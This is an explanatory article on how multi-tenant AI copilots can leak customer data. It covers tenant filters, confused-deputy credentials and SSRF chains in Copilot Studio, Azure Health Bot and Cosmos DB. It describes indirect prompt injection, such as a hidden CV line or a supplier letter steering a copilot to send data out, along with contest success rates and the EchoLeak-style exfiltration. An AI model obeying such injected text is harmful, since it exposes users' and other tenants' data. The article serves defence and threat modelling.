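# Information disclosure in multi-tenant copilots: how data can leak between customers through shared services and databases

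## What is a multi-tenant copilot, and where does customer data sit in it?

A copilot is an AI assistant inside a software product. It answers questions and carries out tasks using the customer's data and the product's functions. For example, a copilot in an email program can summarise a thread, and one in an accounting program can list unpaid bills. Its text comes from a large language model, a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can use a customer's emails or bills only if other software fetches them and puts them into its input.

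Most business software of this sort is multi-tenant, meaning that one provider runs one system that many customer organisations, called tenants, use at once. Two tenants may be competitors, and their records may sit a few rows apart in the same database. Tenant isolation means that neither can read or affect the other's data. Microsoft sets two goals for it in Microsoft 365, its office suite: to prevent customer content from leaking between tenants, and to stop one tenant's actions from harming the service for another. Information disclosure, meaning data reaching someone who is not authorized to see it, is a failure to meet the first goal.

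Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may see or do. Even after a system correctly identifies a user at sign-in, the user's next request can return another customer's invoices if the authorization is wrong.

### Why customers end up on the same machinery

A shared service is any component that serves several tenants or products, such as a database, a search index or the model itself. Providers share components mostly to save money and work. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, a guide for developers, compares separate and shared data stores. Giving each tenant its own store keeps the data apart and prevents one tenant's heavy use from slowing down the others, but it costs more, is harder to manage and can run into the cloud platform's limits. The guide advises against separate stores for a provider with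 many small tenants. A shared store is cheaper and leaves fewer databases to manage, but the developer's main concern becomes keeping each tenant's data isolated.

Providers pool small customers in a shared database because a provider with 5,000 of them would otherwise have 5,000 databases to upgrade, back up and monitor. The case for sharing the model is stronger still, because it occupies expensive hardware even when no one is using it. A provider can also give some tenants separate databases and pool the rest.

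### Alder and Birch

Take an invented company that sells accounting software with a copilot in it. It has two customers: Alder, which makes furniture, and Birch, which runs cafés. The company keeps one table of supplier invoices for both, one index of documents such as contracts and letters, and one model endpoint, the network address to which its software sends text and from which the model's reply comes back. Four rows of the invoices table look like this:

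| invoice_id | tenant_id | supplier | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | alder | Norwell Packaging | £1,250 | paid |
| 1042 | birch | Castle Road Dairy | £8,400 | overdue |
| 1043 | alder | Dunmore Timber | £3,100 | overdue |
| 1044 | birch | Norwell Packaging | £960 | overdue |

Row 1042 belongs to Birch only because of the value in its tenant_id column. A query for overdue invoices returns three rows, two of which are Birch's. Adding the condition that tenant_id is "alder" reduces the result to one row. Microsoft calls this condition a tenant discriminator and tells developers to include one in every query to a shared store. The document index works the same way. Each passage carries a label for the tenant that owns it, but the label has no effect unless the search filters by it.

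### The path of one question

A bookkeeper at Alder asks the copilot which invoices are overdue and what late fee each contract allows. Software called the orchestrator assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and returns the answer. Many parts of the system act under a service credential, a key or token that identifies a program rather than the person it is acting for.

| Stage | Customer data present | Identity in use | Shared by Alder and Birch? |
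|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | The question, and whatever the page already shows | The bookkeeper's | The web application is; the bookkeeper's session is not |
| Sign-in | Name, account, tenant | The bookkeeper's, once the check succeeds | Yes |
| Orchestrator | The question, the conversation so far, everything fetched later | The bookkeeper's token, plus the orchestrator's service credential | Yes |
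| Document search | Both tenants' documents in the index; Alder's passages in the result, if the filter works | Service credential, or the bookkeeper's identity if the orchestrator passes it on | Yes |
| Database query | Both tenants' invoices in the table; Alder's rows in the result, if the filter works | The same choice as for document search | Yes |
| Model | Instructions, question, passages and rows, all as one text | The accounting company's own key | Yes |
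| Answer | The reply, with copies in the chat history and perhaps the logs | The bookkeeper's for reading, a service credential for storing | The stores are |

The user signs in through an identity provider, a service that checks passwords and second factors and issues a token that identifies the user. In this example, the token also identifies the tenant. The web application then sends the question and the token to the orchestrator. Microsoft's developer guide follows the same order.

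The late-fee half of the question calls for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the orchestrator searches a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Alder's contract with Dunmore Timber and Birch's contract with Norwell Packaging both have a clause on late payment, in much the same words. Both clauses match the question well, so a search engine that ranks by relevance alone could return Birch's as readily as Alder's.

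The copilot uses a tool call to get the overdue invoices. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, for the orchestrator to run a particular function, in this case one that lists invoices with a given status. The orchestrator runs it, adds the rows to the text and sends all of it to the model again, so a single question may pass through the model several times. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting models to data and tools. The protocol is designed so that the model never connects directly to a data source; the host application handles every exchange and can refuse a request. The accounting copilot's model likewise has no login to the database, so any of Birch's rows in its input were fetched by another program.

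So the identity under which the program fetches data matters a great deal. Microsoft's guide recommends passing the user's identity through the whole chain, so that the orchestrator or the data store itself can identify who is making the request. Under this arrangement, called delegated access, the service carries the user's identity and gets only that user's permissions. If the orchestrator instead checks the bookkeeper's token and then queries the table under its own credential, the database can distinguish a request for Alder from a request for Birch only by the conditions in the query.

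The model's input briefly combines the company's instructions, the bookkeeper's question, the contract clauses and the invoice rows in one piece of text. The model would retain customer data if the provider trained it on that data, but Microsoft states that it does not train its models on tenants' data or prompts unless a tenant's administrator opts to share data. For the leaks at issue here, the relevant places are the stores that supply the model's input and the copies left behind after it answers.

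A copilot can hold more copies of customer data than a user might guess. For Security Copilot, its assistant for security analysts, Microsoft counts prompts, the information retrieved to answer them, responses, pinned items and uploaded files as customer data. It also keeps system logs that include tenant and account identifiers. In our example, the £3,100 that Alder owes Dunmore Timber was first stored in one row of a table, and after the bookkeeper asked about it, it was also stored in the chat history.

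### Two real copilots, and part of a third

The accounting company is made up, but its layout is common. On its architecture page, Microsoft describes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and the rest of the suite, as "a shared service". When a user types a prompt in one of these apps, Copilot searches for relevant emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open. It does this through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. Copilot adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the result to the model and returns the reply to the app. Microsoft says Copilot also looks up more data in Graph after the model has answered, and runs privacy and compliance checks.

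The separation between tenants is mostly logical, meaning that it relies on permission rules rather than separate machines. Microsoft says Copilot searches only the user's own tenant, even when the user is a guest in another. Copilot differs from the accounting example in that each tenant has its own isolated instance of the orchestrator, according to Microsoft. The tenants still share the model behind it, and Microsoft says authentication and authorization keep their requests apart.

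According to Microsoft's training material, Security Copilot has an orchestrator that draws up a plan for each prompt and then gathers data through plugins, which are sets of tools that connect the assistant to other services. It uses "on-behalf-of authentication", Microsoft's name for a form of delegated access. A Security Copilot role lets an analyst open the product and start a session, but to see security data the analyst needs a separate role in the service that holds it. Shared sessions are an exception. If an analyst shares a session that drew on device records, a colleague can read the full results without having access to those records, because Security Copilot does not repeat the check when someone opens the link. Sharing works only within one tenant, so no data crosses between customers, but it shows how a stored answer can reach people who don't have access to the original source.

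Automated agents complicate identity further. According to Microsoft's glossary for Security Copilot, an administrator who sets up an agent chooses whether it gets its own identity or inherits the administrator's credentials, and that choice determines what data the agent can reach. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, promises a stricter rule for its assistant Rovo. Cross says in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'* that Rovo's agents follow the permissions of the user, never those of the agent's creator. Rovo also sends prompts to outside model providers, including OpenAI and Google, under terms that bar them from storing the text. The shared model may therefore belong to a different company from the one the customer signed up with.

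These are vendors' descriptions of how their own products are meant to work, so they are good evidence of the layout but much weaker evidence that the isolation holds. Permission checks of this kind also enforce whatever permissions exist, sensible or not. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* warns that if an employee has kept access to a former department's files, Copilot will bring up those files in its answers.

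### Why the model cannot be the security boundary

A developer in a hurry might skip the filters, let the orchestrator fetch every customer's overdue invoices, and instruct the model that the user works for Alder and must never be told about other customers. That instruction is a guardrail, a rule meant to limit what the copilot does, and it would probably work in an ordinary demonstration.

It fails as a security measure because a language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparison with databases. Programs query most databases in SQL, and for years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database run them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the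 command and the user's input separately so that the database engine can never treat the input as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This injection is indirect because the candidate never uses the tool. At the accounting company, a user could type the hostile text into the chat, or the document search could retrieve it from a supplier's letter. Either way, the text enters the same input as the company's rule about Alder, and the model has to weigh one against the other.

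Models have become much better at resisting indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the conversation before writing their text, and newer models have since replaced those 13. According to Anthropic figures reported by the news site The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time in a general test and never in 129 browser scenarios. However, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

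None of these tests measured leaks between tenants. They do show that the protection a model offers is a low failure rate, so an attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A correct tenant_id condition, added by ordinary code that the model cannot alter, gives the same result however many times the attacker tries. Researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself, as in *ASIDE* (2025), but they too measure success as a score.

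### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the billing records were lost.

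The compiler used its own permissions to access that file for a user who had no right to it. A program is a confused deputy when it has broad permissions and someone who lacks them gets it to use them. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

The accounting company's orchestrator is in the same position if it queries the table under a service credential that covers every tenant. It acts for the bookkeeper, who is allowed to see Alder's two rows, but its credential can read all four. If the model omits the tenant condition from a query for overdue invoices, whether through a mistake or a prompt injection, the database will return Birch's invoices along with Alder's because the credential permits it.

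Hardy also noticed that the code for writing debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when the staff widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated reason. With a copilot, a similar problem can arise when the permissions stay the same but the source of the queries changes. A reporting function with a credential for the whole invoices table may have run safely for years while engineers wrote all its queries and put the tenant condition in each one. Once the function is connected to a copilot, the model chooses the queries, and the credential still covers the whole table.

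## Who is the attacker, and what counts as a leak between customers?

Hardy's compiler took commands from people with accounts, but a copilot also processes text from people without them. It therefore has more possible attackers, who start with different access and have different goals.

### Four starting positions

The simplest way into a multi-tenant product is to buy a subscription. A paying customer has its own tenant and usually administrator rights inside it, so it can upload documents, connect data sources and, in some products, run code on the provider's machines. The sign-in check doesn't stop this attacker, because the account is real. The attacker wants other tenants' records, or one of the provider's service credentials that would give access to many tenants at once. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom copilots, had a flaw that this kind of attacker could use.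 The Hacker News, in *Copilot Studio Vulnerability* (2024), quotes Microsoft's warning that an "authenticated attacker" could bypass the product's protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker choose where a server sends its network requests.

A low-privileged employee works for one of the customers and has an ordinary account. For example, Alder's warehouse clerk may open delivery notes but not payroll. The clerk probably wants Alder's own restricted files and has no interest in Birch. Fear of getting caught deters many insiders, but that fear depends on good logs. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes a flaw that let users of Microsoft 365 Copilot reach sensitive files without leaving an audit record. According to the entry, Microsoft patched the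 flaw but did not notify customers, so they had no reason to suspect gaps in their logs.

Another possible attacker is an outsider who has no account and can only put text where somebody's copilot will read it, such as in an email, an invoice or a link. To steal the data that the copilot can reach, the outsider needs both an indirect prompt injection and a way to get the data out, because the copilot's answers appear on someone else's screen. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak needed one click from the victim.

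The last attacker position is a user with a tampered client. The client is the web page or app on the user's own device, which the user can alter. This attacker has a valid session and controls everything the client sends, including values that the normal screen doesn't let users edit. Suppose the accounting company's page sent a tenant_id with every question and the orchestrator trusted it. An altered client could send Birch's tenant_id, and the filter would then select Birch's data. The orchestrator should take the tenant from the signed token instead. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Information Disclosure (STRIDE)* gives developers the general rule that a user must not be able to control the key that looks up a record, unless the server can detect the tampering.

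One person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, a paying customer can also modify their own client, so hiding a button or disabling a field restricts only the people who use the client unmodified.

### Information disclosure in STRIDE

Threat modelling is the work of listing attackers and what they could do. STRIDE, a checklist for it, comes from a 1999 Microsoft paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. The letters stand for spoofing (using someone else's identity), tampering (altering data), repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can later prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The missing audit records are a repudiation problem, whatever the clerk then does with the files.

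Microsoft defines information disclosure as the exposure of information to people "who are not supposed to have access to it". Its examples are a user reading a file without having been granted access, and an intruder reading data on its way between two computers. The definition covers both Birch's invoices reaching Alder and Alder's payroll reaching Alder's own clerk. But "supposed to" could refer to what people intend or to what the system permits. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for developers, defines confidentiality as limiting data to the people *intended* to see it, while authorization concerns whom the system *explicitly allows*. These groups differ when someone has set the permissions carelessly.

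Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, applied STRIDE to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. They considered a malicious GPT with an innocent user, an innocent GPT with a malicious user, and a malicious GPT with a malicious user. They then examined five channels by which data enters or leaves: conversation, files, the network, program execution, and logins to other applications. From these they identified 26 attack vectors and showed that 19 were fully or partly realizable in real-world settings. They left some of the others untested to avoid damaging the live system.

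Tao and colleagues' category of information disclosure includes phishing, the gathering of private data, and the exposure of details about the machine that runs a GPT's code. In one demonstration, a GPT presented as a grammar checker copied a user's tax details into its own file and showed the user only the corrected text. Data could also leak from developers to users, who could retrieve the instructions and uploaded files of real public GPTs. Tao and colleagues attribute both leaks to the same design error of keeping the developer's data and the user's data in one virtual environment with no clear separation.

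Tao and colleagues found that when the same user opened two conversations, the machines behind them reported different identifiers. They count this against the platform because it makes an attacker harder to trace. But different identifiers would also be expected if each conversation got its own sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code), which is good for keeping users apart. Tao and colleagues catalogue what is possible on one consumer platform. They give no figures on how often data leaks, and they did not test whether one business customer could read another's records.

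### Four outcomes that reports merge

"Copilot leaked confidential data" can describe at least four different events.

| Outcome | At the accounting company | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Data crosses between tenants | Alder's bookkeeper receives row 1042, Birch's dairy bill | Tenant isolation |
| Data crosses between users of one tenant | Alder's clerk receives a payroll letter that only the directors may open | The permission check on the individual user |
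| A user sees a file that someone shared too widely | The clerk receives the same letter because a director saved it in a folder open to all staff | Alder's own settings, which the software applied correctly |
| Data goes outside under a victim's permissions | Hidden text in a supplier's letter makes the bookkeeper's copilot send Alder's invoices to the supplier | Control over where the copilot can send data |

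The distinction matters because it determines who has to act. Only the provider can repair tenant isolation, and Birch would probably find nothing in its own logs, since the request came from Alder's session. Alder can fix the open folder itself right away. A perfect tenant filter would not have helped against the supplier's letter, because the bookkeeper was entitled to read every row that left.

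One flaw can have more than one outcome, such as the two in the title of OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026). Security Copilot's shared sessions also move data between users of one tenant, but Microsoft designed the product to work that way.

### The confidential emails

Organisations can keep an email out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by labelling it "confidential" and setting a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about where labelled content may go. In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarizing emails with such a label even where a DLP policy was configured, as Microsoft acknowledged in an alert quoted by Windows Central. The fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent reply presumably includes the earlier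 messages in its thread.

According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft first alerted customers on February 3 and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. Microsoft later said the problem had begun on January 21, and on February 19 it was still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining customers.

According to Microsoft, the incident was none of the four outcomes. The company told The Stack that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". If that is right, an employee asked Copilot a question and got back a summary of their own email. The rule that failed governs what Copilot may process, and a company might care about it a good deal because a summary can end up in a chat history that the label does not cover.

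Microsoft also said in that statement that its data protection policies "remained intact". This appears to conflict with its own alert, unless Microsoft meant that the policies stayed switched on while the software failed to apply them. The Stack had also asked whether sensitive information had leaked past trust boundaries inside organisations, but received no answer before publishing.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), which has a software-generated summary, describes this fault as unauthorized access that led to privacy breaches. Nothing in Microsoft's statement or the news coverage indicates that another person saw the emails, though someone who read only the OECD entry would reasonably assume so.

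One coding error in the shared service disabled the same protection for many tenants at once. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect at Amazon Web Services, told The Stack that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". The failure did not require any data to cross between tenants.

### The layoff file

On December 1, 2026, a technology adviser named Kyler Cheatham posted a comic sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, used the sketch to explain oversharing. Many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and group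 memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks when a company adopts Copilot.

Brenda was authorized to read the file, although nobody intended her to. This counts as a leak if information disclosure means unintended access, but not if it means unauthorized access. Brenda's employer would surely consider it a leak.

Brenda already had access to the file before Copilot arrived, and could have found it with enough patience. But the effort of searching gave the file some protection. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, told Fortune that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious humans, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". That seems right, so a permission mistake that was nearly harmless for ten years can become serious on the day the copilot is switched on, even though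 the permission hasn't changed.

Bargury also told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees "who should not have had that access". Zenity sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem being large. The quoted phrase could mean that the employees had access by mistake, which the customer would have to clean up. It could also mean that they had no access and the agent's check failed, which the vendor would have to patch.

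### When the tenant is one person

Consumer products are also hard to classify under this scheme. A personal ChatGPT account is in effect a tenant with one user, so a leak between users is also a leak between customers. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a cross-account flaw of this kind. An attacker who takes over a session gets the victim's permissions, and the server may then apply those permissions correctly to the wrong person. This resembles data being sent outside under a victim's permissions, but if the provider's own system failed to keep the two accounts apart, it makes more sense to count it as an isolation failure.

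The custom GPT files are a less clear case. The developer and the user are separate OpenAI customers, which suggests a leak between tenants, but the developer had put the files into a public assistant. Whether this was a failure of the boundary between tenants or oversharing by the developer depends on what the platform had led the developer to expect.

### What an advisory leaves out

A customer usually learns of a flaw from an entry in the CVE catalogue, which assigns a number to each publicly known vulnerability. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the record for CVE-2026-24307. Its one-sentence description says that a failure to validate some type of input let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a fuller page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre,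 adds that Microsoft knew of no exploitation, that customers don't need to do anything, and that a Microsoft employee found the flaw. Neither page identifies whose information was at risk or who could have received it.

A customer could try to work out the kind of attacker from the severity score, which is based on answers to a fixed set of questions. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, judging that the attacker needs no account, that a victim has to do something, and that the effects reach beyond the component that has the flaw. That sounds like an outsider sending content, with data leaving under the victim's permissions. The US standards agency NIST scored it 7.5, judging that no victim has to do anything and that the effects stay within the component. That sounds more like an attacker who queries the service directly, in which case the data could be anyone's. Microsoft also recorded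 a high impact on integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter data, but this impact is not in the flaw's title or NIST's score.

The title doesn't distinguish one flaw from another either. Microsoft used it again for CVE-2026-24299 (MITRE, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026) and a third time for CVE-2026-26129 (Microsoft, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

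| Advisory | Published | Type of flaw | Microsoft's score | Must a victim act? | Whose data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24307 | January 22, 2026 | Input not properly validated | 9.3 | Yes | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-24299 | March 19, 2026 | Command injection | 5.3 | Yes | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May 7, 2026 | Special elements not neutralized | 7.5 | No | Not stated |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the EchoLeak entry, which has almost the same sentence as these. Copilot Studio's request forgery flaw was also labeled "information disclosure", although its attacker was a signed-in customer.

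Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. Microsoft now issues a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services and tags those that need no customer action. A short record is better than none, but a customer with nothing to install may still have something to decide, such as whether to warn its own clients or a regulator, and for that it needs to know which outcome was possible. The usual argument for withholding detail, that it helps attackers reach people who have not yet patched, is much weaker for a hosted service because the provider has already fixed the only copy. A sentence naming the boundary at risk would give attackers very little.

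### Sideways and down

An attacker with ordinary access to one product can reach another customer's data in two ways. One is to move sideways through shared infrastructure, from a component they are allowed to use to an internal service, sandbox or credential that also serves other tenants. The model may do little here except pass a request along. The other is to go down through the copilot itself, getting past the rules meant to limit its queries and into the database behind it. How much data the attacker can then reach depends on whether the credential used to query the database covers one tenant or all of them.

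## How can a copilot's web requests reach internal services and databases?

Suppose the accounting company lets customers connect outside services to its copilot. Alder's administrator enters the web address of a currency service. When someone at Alder asks for a total in euros, the accounting company's server fetches that address and passes the reply to the copilot. Providers offer features like this because they can't build a connection to every place where customers keep data.

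The administrator chooses the address, but a machine inside the provider's network sends the request. If the administrator enters the address of an internal service that Alder's own computers can't reach, such as the one that manages the provider's databases, that machine may send the request and show the reply in the chat. This is SSRF, and the security company Tenable describes the same kind of misuse in *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*.

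A feature that makes web requests for customers therefore sits inside the provider's trust boundary, where components accept each other's requests with fewer checks, even though the customers who direct it are outside. The server is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, except that much of its authority comes from its place in the network.

### Tokens and allowlists

The big clouds run an instance metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine facts about that machine. The service has a fixed address that works only from the machine itself. It also issues credentials, including tokens for managed identities, which are accounts that the cloud platform assigns to machines or programs. A program asks the metadata service for a token and presents it to other services, so developers don't have to keep passwords in their code, where people can find and steal them.

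But the metadata service doesn't require a password either. It relies on the request coming from the right machine, which a forged request does. If that machine runs a shared service, the token identifies the provider's service, not Alder. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers ACSP Chapter 04*, by the security writer senyuuri, describes how SSRF in a provider's service can lead to the provider's identity, and from there to other tenants' resources.

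Cloud providers have added obstacles to these metadata requests. Microsoft's Azure rejects requests that lack a particular header (a labelled field sent with a web request) or that have a header showing they were forwarded. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires a program to get a session token first and limits how far the reply can travel, but customers have to opt in to enforcement.

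Providers also protect internal services with network allowlists, lists of the addresses that may connect. An allowlist identifies the machine that sent a request but not the customer who caused it. Microsoft's *Improved Guidance for Azure Network Service Tags* (2024) describes this problem in an Azure monitoring service that visits customers' websites to check that they are working. Customers let the service through their firewalls with a service tag, a label that stands for the service's addresses. Every customer's monitoring comes from the same addresses, so one tenant could aim a monitoring request at another tenant's site, and the second tenant's firewall would let it in.

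Tenable reported this in January 2024. Microsoft first confirmed a vulnerability and paid a bounty, then decided that service tags worked as designed but were easy for customers to misunderstand. It found no sign that anyone had abused the tags. Microsoft now tells customers that a service tag is not a security boundary and that a site must also authenticate the requests it receives, for example by checking for a secret token.

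### Copilot Studio, 2024

In mid-2024, a customer building a copilot in Copilot Studio could define a topic, which is a set of phrases that triggers a particular response. The customer could make that response a web request, choose its address and add headers.

Microsoft had blocked direct requests to the metadata service. Tenable's researchers got an error when they tried one, even when they used a domain name that led there. However, the check covered only the address that the customer had entered. A web server can reply with a redirect, which sends the requester to a different address, and Copilot Studio followed redirects to addresses it would have refused to visit directly. Azure's header rules should still have stopped the request at the metadata service, but Copilot Studio let customers write headers in a way that defeated those rules.

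The metadata service then issued a token for the managed identity of the machine running the copilot. Tenable used the token to list what that identity could manage. It found two Azure subscriptions (containers for cloud resources), one of which held an internal database in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service. The identity could retrieve the database's master keys, which allow reading and writing.

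The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's IP addresses, so the keys alone would not have let Tenable's researchers connect from their office. The copilot had one of those addresses, so the researchers sent their database request through it and got a valid response.

Tenable describes the result as read and write access, based on that response and on keys that allow both, though its formal advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, calls the access "apparent". Neither account describes the researchers changing anything. They repeated the test from several tenants and saw no other tenant's data, but they confirmed that the same infrastructure served all of those tenants. They could also reach other machines on the local network without restriction. So a customer could get into a shared internal database, but Tenable didn't know what an attacker could have done with it.

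Tenable reported the flaw on June 21, 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it five days later. On July 2 Tenable reported a possible way around the protections, and by July 18 it could see that fixes had gone out. Microsoft published its own notice on August 6, and Tenable complained that the release was not properly coordinated. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* gives the severity score as 8.5 out of 10. The public record at GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database, lists no exploitation. The flaw's CVE number is CVE-2024-38206, although Tenable's advisory has a different number.

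### Where the chain could have broken

The attack needed every link to hold, so Microsoft had several chances to stop it.

| Link | Design error | Control that would have broken or limited the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The check covered only the address the customer entered | Check the final destination, or refuse redirects |
| Metadata service | Requests directed by customers could reach it, with headers the customers controlled | Block the route in the network, and keep security headers out of customers' hands |
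| Managed identity | Its token gave access to internal resources that a web request feature has no use for | Give the identity only the permissions the feature needs |
| Master keys | The identity could retrieve them | Turn off master keys and give each program its own limited role |
| Database firewall | It admitted the same machines that sent customers' requests | Admit only the components that use the database, and send customers' requests from elsewhere |
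| Shared infrastructure | One internal environment served many tenants | Separate data and credentials by tenant |

An identity with narrow permissions is more valuable than redirect checks because it limits the damage from any way in, including those nobody has found yet. Checking redirects closes only one way in, and someone may later find another. Separating tenants would not have kept Tenable out, but it would have reduced the blast radius (the customers and data exposed if a component is compromised).

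The database's two protections, a firewall and a required key, were also not independent. One machine could both get through the firewall and obtain the key, so anyone who controlled that machine's requests got past both.

### Azure Health Bot

Tenable found the same redirect error that year in Azure Health Bot, a Microsoft service that healthcare organisations use to build chatbots for patients and staff. Bots can have "data connections" to outside systems such as a patient portal. Tenable's *Compromising Microsoft's AI Healthcare Chatbot Service* (2024) describes how a redirect from one of these connections reached the metadata service, which returned a token for a subscription that belonged to Microsoft. The resources listed in that subscription included hundreds that belonged to other customers.

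The researchers stopped there and reported the flaw on June 17, 2024. They never opened the resources, so they saw no patient records. The flaw was still worse for customers than the one Tenable showed in Copilot Studio. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024), the tokens allowed management of other tenants' resources. Whether an attacker could have read medical data depends on what each bot stored and what the management rights covered. Tenable thought an attacker could likely have moved further.

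Microsoft classified the Health Bot flaw as elevation of privilege and the Copilot Studio flaw as information disclosure, although the Health Bot flaw was the one that exposed other customers' resources. A customer who searched the advisories for "information disclosure" would have missed the Health Bot flaw, the more alarming of the two.

Microsoft fixed the data connections by rejecting all redirects. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked, but found much the same flaw in a neighbouring function that validates connections to systems using FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. The first fix didn't cover this function, which had its own code for making requests. Customers couldn't set headers in it, which made the metadata service harder to reach, and Microsoft said the flaw gave no access across tenants. The company had a fix for the second flaw ready within three days.

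Responsible researchers rightly stop when they see other customers' names, so the published evidence tends not to show whether an attacker could read those customers' data, which is what matters most to them.

### ChaosDB and the database underneath

Researchers from the security company Wiz went further with ChaosDB, a 2021 flaw in Cosmos DB itself. Cosmos DB included notebooks, documents in which customers could run their own code on Microsoft's machines. The flaw was not SSRF in the strict sense, because customers didn't have to trick a server into making requests. The firewall rules that blocked their code from reaching the metadata service and other internal addresses were inside the container, the closed-off environment where the code ran. A configuration mistake gave the researchers full control of the container, and they deleted the rules.

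Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* reports that the company's researchers obtained 25 certificates, with the matching private keys, from an internal service. One certificate opened the region's management system, which listed more than 500 database instances, including other customers'. Another decrypted those customers' primary keys, each equivalent to a root password. The first certificate also worked on systems in other regions that were open to the internet. Wiz concluded that it could prove it had full administrative access to the databases of thousands of companies.

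Customer data was therefore reachable, but it is less clear whether anyone read it. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that "no customer data was accessed" by third parties or researchers. Wiz says in its timeline that it "gained unauthorized access to Cosmos DB accounts" on August 9. Both statements can be true if Wiz obtained working keys but didn't read the data they gave access to. Customers with exposed keys should replace them in either case, and Microsoft told the customers it considered affected to do so.

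Microsoft also encouraged Cosmos DB customers to use role-based access, in which each user or program signs in under its own identity, so the logs can show which one it was, unlike with a shared master key. Three years later, the identity used by Microsoft's Copilot Studio could still retrieve the master keys to an internal Cosmos DB.

In 2025, Wiz found the same pattern on a larger scale in the same database service, Cosmos DB. A query written in Gremlin, one of the query languages the service accepts, could break out of its restrictions and run code on the gateway that carries out customers' queries. The gateway connected to each customer's database with that customer's primary key, and it could obtain a signing key to retrieve those primary keys. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that the signing key worked for every account in every region. This included accounts cut off from the public internet,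 because the gateway enforced that restriction. Microsoft's own databases were exposed too, and Microsoft Copilot stores data in Cosmos DB.

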